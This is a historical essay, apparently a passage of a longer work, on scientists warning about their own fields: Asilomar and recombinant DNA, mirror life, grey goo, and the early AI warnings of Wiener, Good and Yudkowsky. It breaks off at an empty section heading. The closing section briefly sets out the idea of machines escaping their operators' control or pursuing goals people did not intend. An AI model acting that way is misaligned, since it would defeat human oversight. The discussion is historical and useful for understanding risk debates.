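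That changed because of an enzyme called EcoRI, which a student in Herbert Boyer's San Francisco laboratory had isolated. EcoRI cuts DNA at one particular sequence. Mertz discovered that the cut ends are "sticky", meaning that each has a short overhang that pairs with the overhang on any other piece cut by the same enzyme. A researcher could therefore cut DNA from two organisms with EcoRI, mix the pieces and let them join. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, had a plasmid that EcoRI cut in only one place, so he and Boyer could open the ring, insert a gene and return it to *E. coli* to multiply. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Distillations' history of the affair, quotes Berg as saying that this "made it possible for anybody to do anything".

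Boyer described the work at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, and someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to form a committee. That summer John Morrow, one of Berg's students, helped Cohen and Boyer put frog genes into *E. coli* without telling him. Berg also kept getting calls from scientists who wanted his materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked, he found that they had not considered the risks.

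### The letter of July 1974

Berg's committee met at MIT on 17 April 1974. Norton Zinder, one of its members, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Their letter appeared in July with eleven signatories, including Berg, Boyer, Cohen, Watson and David Baltimore, an MIT virologist.

The pause they asked for covered experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance, new toxins or DNA from animal viruses. It did not cover work like Morrow's, which joined ordinary animal genes to bacterial DNA. The signatories advised scientists only to "carefully weigh" such experiments. They wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up the advisory committee, and they wanted the international meeting held early in 1975.

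Nobody could enforce the halt, but laboratories around the world observed it. Baltimore set aside polio studies that used the new technique. Roy Curtiss, an Alabama microbiologist, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop his own experiments and arguing that some of the restrictions should be tighter.

Some Europeans suspected the Americans' motives. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes Charles Weissmann, a Zürich biologist, recalling a colleague's complaint that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop". The colleague said the Americans had already obtained very interesting results and would probably carry on while everyone else waited. There is no evidence that this was the plan, but Stanford did apply for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the halt.

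### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 molecular biologists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had chosen the final guest list. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. Baltimore opened the meeting by telling the scientists that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

The biologists found it hard to agree, because no one knew how large the risks were and they had stopped the experiments that might have shown this. A panel on plasmids proposed a detailed set of restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked the panel's members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. When Watson called for the halt to end without such restrictions, Singer immediately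 asked him what had changed in the six months since he signed the letter.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, led a session on a way round the impasse. Until then the discussion had mostly been about physical containment, meaning sealed rooms, filters and safer ways of handling liquids. Brenner argued that scientists could also weaken the bacteria and viruses themselves, so that any that escaped would die. Several participants stayed up that night and designed a safer virus on paper.

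On the third evening, a panel of lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society. Roger Dworkin explained how an injured worker or neighbour might sue them, and added that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. Berg recalled that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH later that year, writes that the scientists then resolved to unite and show they could finish what they had started.

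The organisers worked through the night and produced a statement by morning. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, its two principles were that scientists should plan containment as part of the experiment and match its strictness to the estimated risk. The organisers sorted experiments into four tiers, with putting frog genes into a bacterium near the bottom and putting cancer genes into a human virus near the top. Higher tiers required more secure laboratories. Some experiments were to remain off limits.

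Berg called the final vote as the lunch bell rang. Cohen objected that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The next day, the new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. Private companies had no federal grants to lose, so the guidelines did not bind them.

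### Control passes to outsiders

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard should be allowed to do the research at all. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second most secure grade. Its notice of a public meeting, in the classified section of the local paper, mentioned renovation and viruses but not recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the plan and invited a councillor to hear their arguments. An alternative newspaper then ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

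Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He asked the press whether scientists were about to answer "Dr. Frankenstein's dream". But he also made the serious point that the neighbours would bear the risk. When a Harvard biochemist assured him that the work was safe, he replied that he had once woken to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River, where the city's sewers overflowed. The dean of Harvard's School of Public Health conceded that he would sympathise if the laboratory were in his own town.

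The council stopped the work for three months and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer, a former mayor and a community activist. The board visited laboratories, staged a debate between two Nobel Prize winners and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines plus some safeguards of its own. It also wrote that scientists should not settle such questions within "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". The council turned the board's recommendations into law.

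Other cities debated their own rules, and Congress took up the subject too. One resolution proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an 11-member national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills.

Berg, who had asked the world's biologists to halt experiments, now spent much of his time trying to stop these measures, travelling the country to ask politicians to reject them. He told Congress that controls on the methods of research would "discourage and disillusion young scientists". When a Californian legislator implied that he supported a bill to make the NIH's restrictions permanent, he wrote back that he was "unalterably opposed" to it.

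### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

Congress passed none of the bills. Kennedy withdrew support for his own after scientists lobbied against it. The NIH loosened its guidelines at the end of 1978, moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern in January 1980, and made the guidelines voluntary the following year, according to Distillations.

Scientists mainly justified this with new evidence about *E. coli*. The strain they used, K-12, came from a patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. Participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth concluded that scientists were very unlikely to turn K-12 into a dangerous gut infection by accident. In February 1978 Berg drafted a revision of his famous letter, reporting that more than 250 studies had shown "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". He never published it because the pressure for legislation was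 already fading.

The Falmouth argument was the better of the two. Scientists had done those 250 studies under the new precautions, so the absence of accidents did not show how dangerous the work would have been without them.

Charles Weiner, a historian who interviewed many of the participants, linked the relaxation to the Reagan administration's pro-business deregulation. That may help explain the last steps, but Reagan took office in January 1981, a year after the NIH had put most experiments in its lowest category. Commercial pressure predated his administration. Boyer had co-founded Genentech in 1976 to sell drugs made with the technique, and its shares doubled on their first day of trading in October 1980, the same day Berg learned that he had won a Nobel Prize.

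Local rules lasted longer. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own. Scheffler argues that these rules helped the industry, because a company that followed them had less reason to fear a sudden shutdown by the town. In 1982, while the Cambridge firm Biogen was negotiating with the city for a larger plant, one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president ended up taking water samples from the sewers. The densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world grew up around Cambridge, the city that had come closest to banning the work, so the biologists were wrong to fear that local politicians would ruin their field.

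### Second thoughts

Watson turned against the letter almost immediately. He called himself a "jackass" for signing it and in 1977 described the whole affair as "hopelessly overblown". He considered it a tactical mistake by scientists frightened by dangers they had imagined, and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s.

Berg was less willing to commit himself. In March 1977 the journalist Jim Lehrer asked him on television whether he regretted speaking out. Berg said that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", but that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it again. In private he was gloomier, and told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". He grew prouder of Asilomar with age, and later said, "We bungled things, but we built some sort of edifice."

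Both men mostly regretted the public reaction, though Watson also came to think the danger was imaginary. The same evidence reassured Berg in 1978, but he still thought the warning had been right when he gave it. His position is reasonable, since nobody in 1974 had tested what the altered bacteria would do.

### What the organisers left off the agenda

The clearest evidence that the organisers deliberately excluded a subject concerns biological weapons. In his opening remarks, Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", then said the meeting was "not designed to deal with that question". The plasmid panel had just written that military use was perhaps the greatest hazard and had urged an international treaty against it. The organisers left this out of their statement.

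*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) draws on the work of Susan Wright, a historian of science who listened to the tapes of the last session at Asilomar. It describes how some participants kept trying to add a line saying that certain experiments were too dangerous to do at all. When they asked what had happened to the panel's text, Baltimore answered, "That was a conscious decision." People had told him at length that this was a philosophical question about free inquiry. Berg then offered a vaguer sentence, which ruled out some experiments with "the type of containment available today" and did not mention weapons.

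The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme, called FERMENT, to make weapons with recombinant DNA, and a statement from Asilomar would not have stopped it. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the meeting anyway, and in 1980 its members agreed that it covered the new technique. But the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, the person best placed to explain the military danger, was not at Asilomar. He had helped persuade President Nixon to give up America's biological weapons, and he had isolated the first restriction enzyme, the class that includes EcoRI. Cobb found no sign in the archives that Berg had considered inviting him.

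Human genetic engineering had been part of the argument from the start. When Berg presented his SV40 plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people argued until midnight. By the journalist John Lear's account, young Europeans in the audience brought up Hitler, and Berg, who wanted to discuss health hazards instead, could not get a chance to speak. Berg and his fellow organisers set the terms of the discussion at Asilomar, which was about health hazards.

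Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, argues that Asilomar narrowed a much older debate. In the 1950s and 1960s, prominent geneticists had themselves promoted cloning and selective breeding as ways to improve humanity. By the late 1970s, when members of the public voiced worries about these ideas, molecular biologists accused them of confusing fact with science fiction.

The meeting did not take up commercial use either, though Berg knew about Stanford's patent application. Some of his colleagues in the biochemistry department objected to the application, and the university replied that owning the patent would help it enforce safe practice. Yi finds little evidence that it did. In the race to clone the gene for insulin, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the safety rules that came out of Asilomar.

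The scientists were fairly open about wanting to keep legislators out. When the plasmid panel presented its restrictions, Lederberg warned of their "crystallizing into legislation". By Fredrickson's account, the lawyers' predictions about government made the scientists determined to agree on something. Fear of legislation helps to explain why they settled on a narrow set of technical rules in 1975, but it does not explain their original worry, because Pollack, Mertz and Berg were already concerned about the SV40 experiment in 1971, when no politician was paying attention.

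### Whether Asilomar worked

Baltimore said long afterwards that "things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did". Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, also counts the halt as a success, because scientists could seal an altered bacterium in a laboratory, study how dangerous it was, and then relax the precautions if the results were reassuring. He argues that this would not work for editing the genes of human embryos, because there is no comparable way to separate the research from its use.

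Critics mostly object to who made the decision and how they defined the problem. Weiner, like Wright, faulted the participants for reducing a question about society to one about laboratory safety. Science for the People, an activist group of left-wing scientists, sent the meeting an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. Nobody formally discussed it, and Brenner said that most people "just read and threw away" their copies. Cobb thinks the group's absence left a whole point of view out of the meeting, so the scientists were unprepared when they then met it in public. One member, Jonathan King, said that inviting a single left-winger among 150 people would have been a set-up.

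J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the politics of bioscience, makes the broadest criticism. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, he argues that the meeting's real legacy is the habit of scientific self-regulation rather than any particular rule. He thinks that letting scientists govern themselves may win them public acquiescence for a while, but that in the long run it has produced "reactive distrust".

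Events in Cambridge offer some support for Hurlbut's argument. The public learned about the research after the scientists had settled the terms, and many people were angry. But a board of residents examined the research and let it go ahead, so the scientists could probably have included outsiders much earlier without the research being stopped. Asilomar seems to have prevented laboratory accidents, although the danger may have been small to begin with.

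Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University who organised an anniversary summit at Asilomar in 2025, told Distillations that he admired how its participants had made room for disagreement and changed their minds. He thought people arguing about AI should recover the feeling of a moment when the science was unsettled.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, two months before the anniversary, another group of biologists warned about bacteria built entirely from mirror-image molecules, which some of the biologists had been trying to make (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that differ like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

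The immune system recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so it might not fight off a mirror bacterium. Antibiotics might fail too, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might be unable to infect it. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) explains the fear that such an organism could spread unchecked through people, crops and wildlife.

Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the authors included two Nobel laureates and recipients of a $3 million grant that the National Science Foundation awarded in 2019 to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, two biochemists who had hoped to help create mirror life, now argued that nobody should do so without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Adamala told Scientific American in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list the steps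 needed to build a mirror cell and that "it's not science fiction anymore".

These authors had not turned against their field. In an interview with Stanford (2024), one of them worried that the warning would add to people's fear of biotechnology, and said that bioengineering had no future without "the routine building of entire cells".

Berg and his colleagues asked for a halt when they could already do the experiments, whereas the scientists who warned about mirror life spoke up at a much earlier stage. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the RAND research institute, Glickstein (2026) puts the first mirror organism perhaps ten to thirty years away, and Ireland reports that no group is known to be building one. A ban on the organism itself would therefore require little sacrifice, because nobody has a product or a working laboratory method to give up. The early timing also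 means the evidence about the danger is theoretical.

The harder argument is about research that could lead to mirror life. Mirror versions of single proteins could make good drugs, since they seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Progress in both fields would make a mirror cell easier to build. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an international group of experts, warned that such work might accidentally make mirror life possible and called for more effort to prevent this. The United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisory board then concluded, in a brief that Ireland dates to March 2026, that the ability to make mirror life was growing. Laboratories had already made mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material.

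Cara reported in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (June 2026) that some scientists were pushing to ban or heavily restrict mirror-life research. At a Geneva panel that year hosted by the science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, the foundation's adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). The scientists have not yet agreed on how far short of a living mirror cell the research should have to stop.

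## How did nanotechnology's first advocates make its dangers famous, and what did it cost them?

Unlike the biologists who warned about mirror life, Eric Drexler could not list the steps for making the machines behind his 1986 warning about grey goo. He had to persuade readers that the machines were possible before he could frighten anyone about them, so the warning came in a book that was mostly about their benefits.

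*Engines of Creation* starts with living cells. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins small molecules in the order specified by a strand of RNA. To Drexler, this proved that a molecular machine could follow a program and build complicated things. He thought engineers could improve on the ribosome with an "assembler", a box supporting a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. The arm would follow instructions on a tape and hold reactive molecules against an unfinished structure, where they would bond. An assembler could build in diamond or sapphire instead of the soft protein that cells largely use.

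Drexler described how assemblers could grow a rocket engine. An operator would fill a steel vat with a milky fluid full of assemblers. They would gather around a "seed" computer that held the plans, link up in the shape of the engine, build it and float away. The job would take less than a day, and the engine would weigh over 90% less than a metal one. Drexler expected assemblers to make almost anything else from common materials, including tiny devices that could repair human cells.

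The ability to self-replicate made assemblers both productive and dangerous. Nobody could afford a vat full of them unless they could build more of themselves. Drexler wrote that the difference between an ordinary assembler system and a self-copying one would lie "entirely in the assembler's programming".

Drexler's chapter on the dangers, "Engines of Destruction", covers deliberate misuse as well as accidents. He wrote that a government could use replicators to build weapons in days, or to wage a kind of programmable germ warfare. It would no longer need workers, so a cruel government might get rid of its people. He also discussed thinking machines in the chapter, and some of nanotechnology's early enthusiasts were later among the first to warn about AI.

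Drexler also proposed safeguards. Engineers could build replicators that stopped after a fixed number of copies or that needed an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. They could experiment inside sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, which would incinerate their contents if anyone broke in. Eventually the world would need "active shields", swarms of defensive machines that worked like an immune system. He admitted that a dangerous replicator would be much easier to design than a shield against it. He thought only totalitarian policing could indefinitely prevent people from developing replicators, and concluded that a trustworthy government had to develop them first, which is roughly what Szilard had concluded about uranium.

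Around the same time, Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to promote the technology and "help prepare society" for it.

### Doubling every 1,000 seconds

In his best-known calculation, Drexler roughly estimated how long a replicator would take to copy itself. He put one assembler at about a million atoms. With several arms, a tape reader and a simple computer, the whole replicator would contain less than 150 million, which he raised to a billion to be safe. He assumed that it could place a million atoms a second, a little faster than the quickest enzymes process molecules. At that rate it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

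Because the copies also make copies, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, long enough for 36 doublings, so one machine becomes 2^36, or about 69 billion. If only the original machine made copies, there would be 36 new ones.

All 69 billion replicators would weigh little more than a milligram, assuming their atoms are about as heavy as carbon atoms. But by Drexler's reckoning, if the doubling continued, the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two.

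Drexler knew this could not really happen, and added that the bottle of chemicals the replicators were floating in would run dry long before then. The calculation assumes that every replicator always has enough energy and raw material within reach, never breaks down and never overheats. Drexler did consider heat elsewhere in the book, where he wrote that if assemblers built a solid slab a metre thick in a day, each square metre would give off enough heat to cook hundreds of steaks.

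Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, worked out what would slow self-replicating nanomachines in the natural environment. Robert Freitas was a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, so he was a promoter too. Ordinary rock contains very little usable energy, so he expected replicators to live on plants and animals, which would supply both carbon and fuel. Living things are short of some elements the machines would need, and collecting enough sulphur could slow the copying by a factor of up to 41. Replicators drifting on the wind from one place would take about a month to spread around the world, though releasing them in thousands of places could cut that to hours.

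Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. At that rate, a swarm that warmed the planet by only 4°C or so would need about 20 months to consume all life on the surface. A swarm that finished in about a week would heat the Earth's surface to around 230°C, which is hot enough to ignite wood and other material the machines would need to consume.

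Those figures are hard to reconcile with Drexler's warning that it might take only days. But they depend on the 100-megajoule figure. If the machines gave off only a thousandth as much heat, which Drexler thought possible in theory, the last doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling the water around them. Freitas knew of no design that efficient. He thought replicators able to eat the natural world were very unlikely to arise by accident, because someone would have to work long and hard to design them.

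### From Wired to the Mail on Sunday

Far more people heard about grey goo from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued in a Wired magazine essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans extinct. Markoff (2000) reported that Joy was "breaking ranks" with a usually optimistic and self-satisfied industry.

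Joy had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and found it soothing. He felt less need to stay up all night working on problems if nanotechnology was going to solve most of them anyway. He used to give people the homework of designing a vampire with nanotechnology, with extra credit for an antidote. Then physicists convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, and he moved on to other things. In the summer of 1999 one of them, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy went back to the book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on the dangers.

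Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, later explained that he had described the worst case because he feared people would fall in love with the benefits and ignore the risks. Joy had done just that when he first read Drexler. When he reread him, he thought some of the safeguards were naive and the danger was greater than Drexler had believed. Joy wrote that a bomb goes off once, "but one bot can become many", and that making a bot would take knowledge rather than rare materials. He expected assemblers within about twenty years, which turned out to be too soon.

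Joy called for "relinquishment", by which he meant that scientists should give up research on self-replicating technologies. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose cheerful predictions had first alarmed Joy in a hotel bar, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the work was inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Two years later, Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about a runaway swarm of tiny machines.

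The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, was worried about a more immediate danger. In January 2003 it called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, because companies were putting extremely small particles into products without knowing whether they were toxic. It also discussed self-replicating machines, which made the headlines. That April the Mail on Sunday reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. He wrote the next year that he had never used the expression and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. By then the British government had asked the Royal Society (the national academy of sciences) and the Royal Academy of Engineering to look into nanotechnology.

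### Smalley's objections

A lot of public money now depended on the word "nanotechnology". In 2001 the United States launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a programme worth billions of dollars, and officials and businesses forecast a trillion-dollar market within ten years. Most of the research was on materials such as coatings, fine particles and carbon nanotubes, and had little to do with assemblers. Many of the chemists and physicists involved had done similar work before it was called nanotechnology.

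One of the initiative's leading supporters was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, reported that Smalley thought talk of the dangers threatened public support for the field. Drexler quoted him as saying, "We should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology." The Foresight Institute claimed that he attacked the idea of assemblers because he feared for the government's funding. The institute was not neutral, but Smalley plainly did want to protect the programme. He could also have believed his scientific objections, which were serious.

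Smalley wrote in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world", as quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. His first objection was "fat fingers". A chemical reaction involves many atoms in a tiny space, and he thought an assembler would need a separate finger to control each one. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too thick to fit. His second objection, "sticky fingers", was that an atom would bond to the finger that picked it up and might not come off.

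Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News printed that December with three more letters. He had never proposed fingers that hold individual atoms, and he accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to each other, so a machine only has to bring a reactive molecule to the right place, as enzymes and ribosomes do without fingers.

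Smalley began his reply warmly, saying that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had drawn him into nanotechnology. He then argued that known enzymes work in water and cannot make anything that water would break down, so they cannot produce steel, copper or silicon crystals. He said that if Drexler's assembler used enzymes, it could build little that living things don't already build, and if it worked without water, Drexler should explain the new chemistry.

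Drexler replied that his factories would resemble ordinary ones, with computers, conveyors and positioning devices, but would be small enough to sit on a desk. They would contain no enzymes, cells or roaming nanobots. Conveyors would bring molecules together only where engineers wanted a reaction, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, for the details.

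Smalley thought Drexler had dodged the question. He wrote that two molecules pushed together will usually react in the wrong way, just as you cannot make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

Smalley ended by describing a visit to some 700 schoolchildren near Houston, who had been asked to write essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Of the top thirty essays, which he read, nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler.

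Drexler and Smalley agreed that no machine could build things by gripping single atoms with lots of fingers, but Drexler had never wanted to build things that way. They did not settle whether Drexler's factories could work. Smalley had shown that the chemistry would be difficult, but not that it was impossible. Self-replication itself cannot be the problem, since cells copy themselves, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* rightly points out that Smalley's two objections concern how a machine would join molecules. Smalley was also wrong to infer from Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy that Drexler implicitly agreed the idea could not work.

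Still, Drexler was proposing a new kind of manufacturing, so it was up to him to say which reactions it would use. In these letters he mostly described the factory where they would take place. He also asked repeatedly for an independent scientific review. A US National Research Council committee considered this kind of manufacturing in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become.

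### Who counted as a nanotechnologist

Smalley called assemblers impossible instead of arguing that engineers would keep them under control. This dismissed the danger more thoroughly, but it also dismissed the cures, spacecraft and cheap goods that Drexler had promised. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, complained that this position "denies both the promise and the peril". It suited researchers with more modest promises, who could keep using Drexler's term "nanotechnology" without being held responsible for the assemblers he had proposed.

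Sociologists call arguments over who belongs in a science "boundary work". MIT Technology Review described nanotechnology's boundaries as "still being drawn in a sometimes contentious debate". It put Smalley among the scientists who were only beginning to understand matter at the nanoscale, and Drexler among a few who "maintain they have it all but figured out".

Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin, who studied the exchange, paid particular attention to its setting, largely magazines, which gained readers from a fight between famous opponents. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, quote their finding that this coverage made "irreconcilable dichotomies out of an ambiguous set of uncertainties". Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to collaborate on developing the technology responsibly. That may be too hopeful, since the two sides disagreed about which technology they were developing.

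The scare does not seem to have cost the mainstream field much money. On 3 December 2003, two days after the letters appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. Drexler, who had spent years trying to get the government to fund molecular manufacturing, did less well. He told Smalley that the "dangerous illusion" that it could not work had held back the research. He later wrote that efforts to distance other research from grey goo had "spur[red] false scientific denials" of his original ideas.

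Drexler has a stake in how this story is told, and fear of grey goo cannot explain all the resistance he met. Around 1990, a decade before the Wired essay, physicists had told Joy that nanotechnology might not work, and there was no big federal programme to protect then. Some chemists would probably have rejected assemblers even if Drexler had never mentioned the danger, but the warning gave them another reason to keep away from him.

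### Drexler plays down the goo

In June 2004, eighteen years after he made runaway replicators famous, Drexler published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" with Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, presented the paper as an answer to the "overactive fear of grey goo" in *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004).

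Phoenix and Drexler argued that free-floating replicators were a clumsy way to make things and that simple robot arms fixed inside a larger factory would work better. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), an arm taken out of the factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". The factory itself, like a desktop printer, could not move on its own. It would also need purified raw materials, so it could not use leaves instead.

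Drexler still held that no physical law forbids runaway replication, but he now thought nobody had a reason to do the difficult engineering. That is a decent argument about accidents, because companies are unlikely to build a complicated and dangerous machine when a simpler one works better. It is weaker when someone wants to do harm, and Drexler said the main danger was deliberate misuse of powerful technology. His 1986 book had said much the same about governments, but newspapers quoted those passages less.

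Drexler did not regret describing the risks, because he thought leaving them out would have been irresponsible. But he wished he had picked a less catchy name than "grey goo". He wrote that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have drawn less attention. He also wished he had started talking about desktop factories sooner, since people would then have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He had published that design in 1992, but in 2004 people still associated nanotechnology with swarms of self-replicating machines.

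### Particles already on sale

In their July 2004 report, the British academies found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They gave much more attention to manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes. A substance can behave differently when its particles are very small, so a safety test on the ordinary form may not be enough. The academies recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, and that companies avoid releasing them into the environment until scientists knew more. This position was close to the ETC Group's original concern, although the academies did not ask for a moratorium.

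The new debate attracted less attention. In November 2006 an American environmental group asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles, such as containers meant to keep food fresh. Amazon and the retailer Sharper Image responded by deleting the word "nanotechnology" from their product descriptions. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* that the public hardly noticed.

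In mid-2007, Scheufele and colleagues compared scientists' worries about nanotechnology with the public's. They telephoned 1,015 American adults and mailed the same questions to about 1,000 of the country's most cited nanotechnology researchers, 363 of whom replied. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, more than 30% of the scientists thought nanotechnology might cause new health problems, compared with 20% of the public. For pollution, the figures were 20% and 15%. The health gap is too big to be due to chance, but the pollution gap is only just larger than chance might produce in samples of this size.

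The public worried more about the other five risks in the survey, including lost jobs and tiny surveillance devices, so the scientists were not more pessimistic overall. They were also more hopeful about the benefits. Dietram Scheufele, the lead author, explained that the scientists were saying "we don't know. The research hasn't been done," rather than reporting known harm.

The pattern may not hold everywhere. *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007) found that the public in Switzerland worried more than the experts did. But it surveyed only 46 experts, who were not chosen at random, so the American survey is better evidence of what scientists thought.

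Self-replicating robots ranked last among the seven risks. About one in ten members of the public and about one in twenty researchers considered them a danger, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009). The frightened essay-writers in Houston were therefore unusual, perhaps because they had read more about nanotechnology than most adults.

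## How did the people building AI come to warn about it?

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent part of the Second World War working on a machine to predict where an enemy aircraft would fly, so that gunners could aim ahead of it. The work led him to cybernetics, his name for the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. He came to distrust some of the people who wanted to use it, and in 1947 he published a letter refusing to send one of his papers to an engineer working on missiles.

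In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener warned that a machine might act too fast for its owners to stop it once they noticed it was doing the wrong thing. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, credits him with the worry, still held by researchers, that "the purpose put into the machine" may not match what people want.

In a paper from the mid-1960s, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, both hoped for and feared an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Since those tasks include designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good began by declaring that "the survival of man" depended on building one early. He added that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how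 to keep it under control". According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He wanted to create superhuman AI as soon as possible, partly because he feared that someone would destroy the world with nanotechnology first. In later essays he explained that he had expected any mind much smarter than ours to work out for itself what was right.

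Yudkowsky soon decided that a superhuman AI would be good only if its designers made it so. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) traces the habit of dividing future superintelligences into friendly and hostile ones, with the best or worst imaginable results, to Yudkowsky's 2001 work. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began to focus on the dangers of AI, and in 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He had stopped promoting the technology he warned about, but most of the people who came after him kept promoting it.

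### Three laboratories

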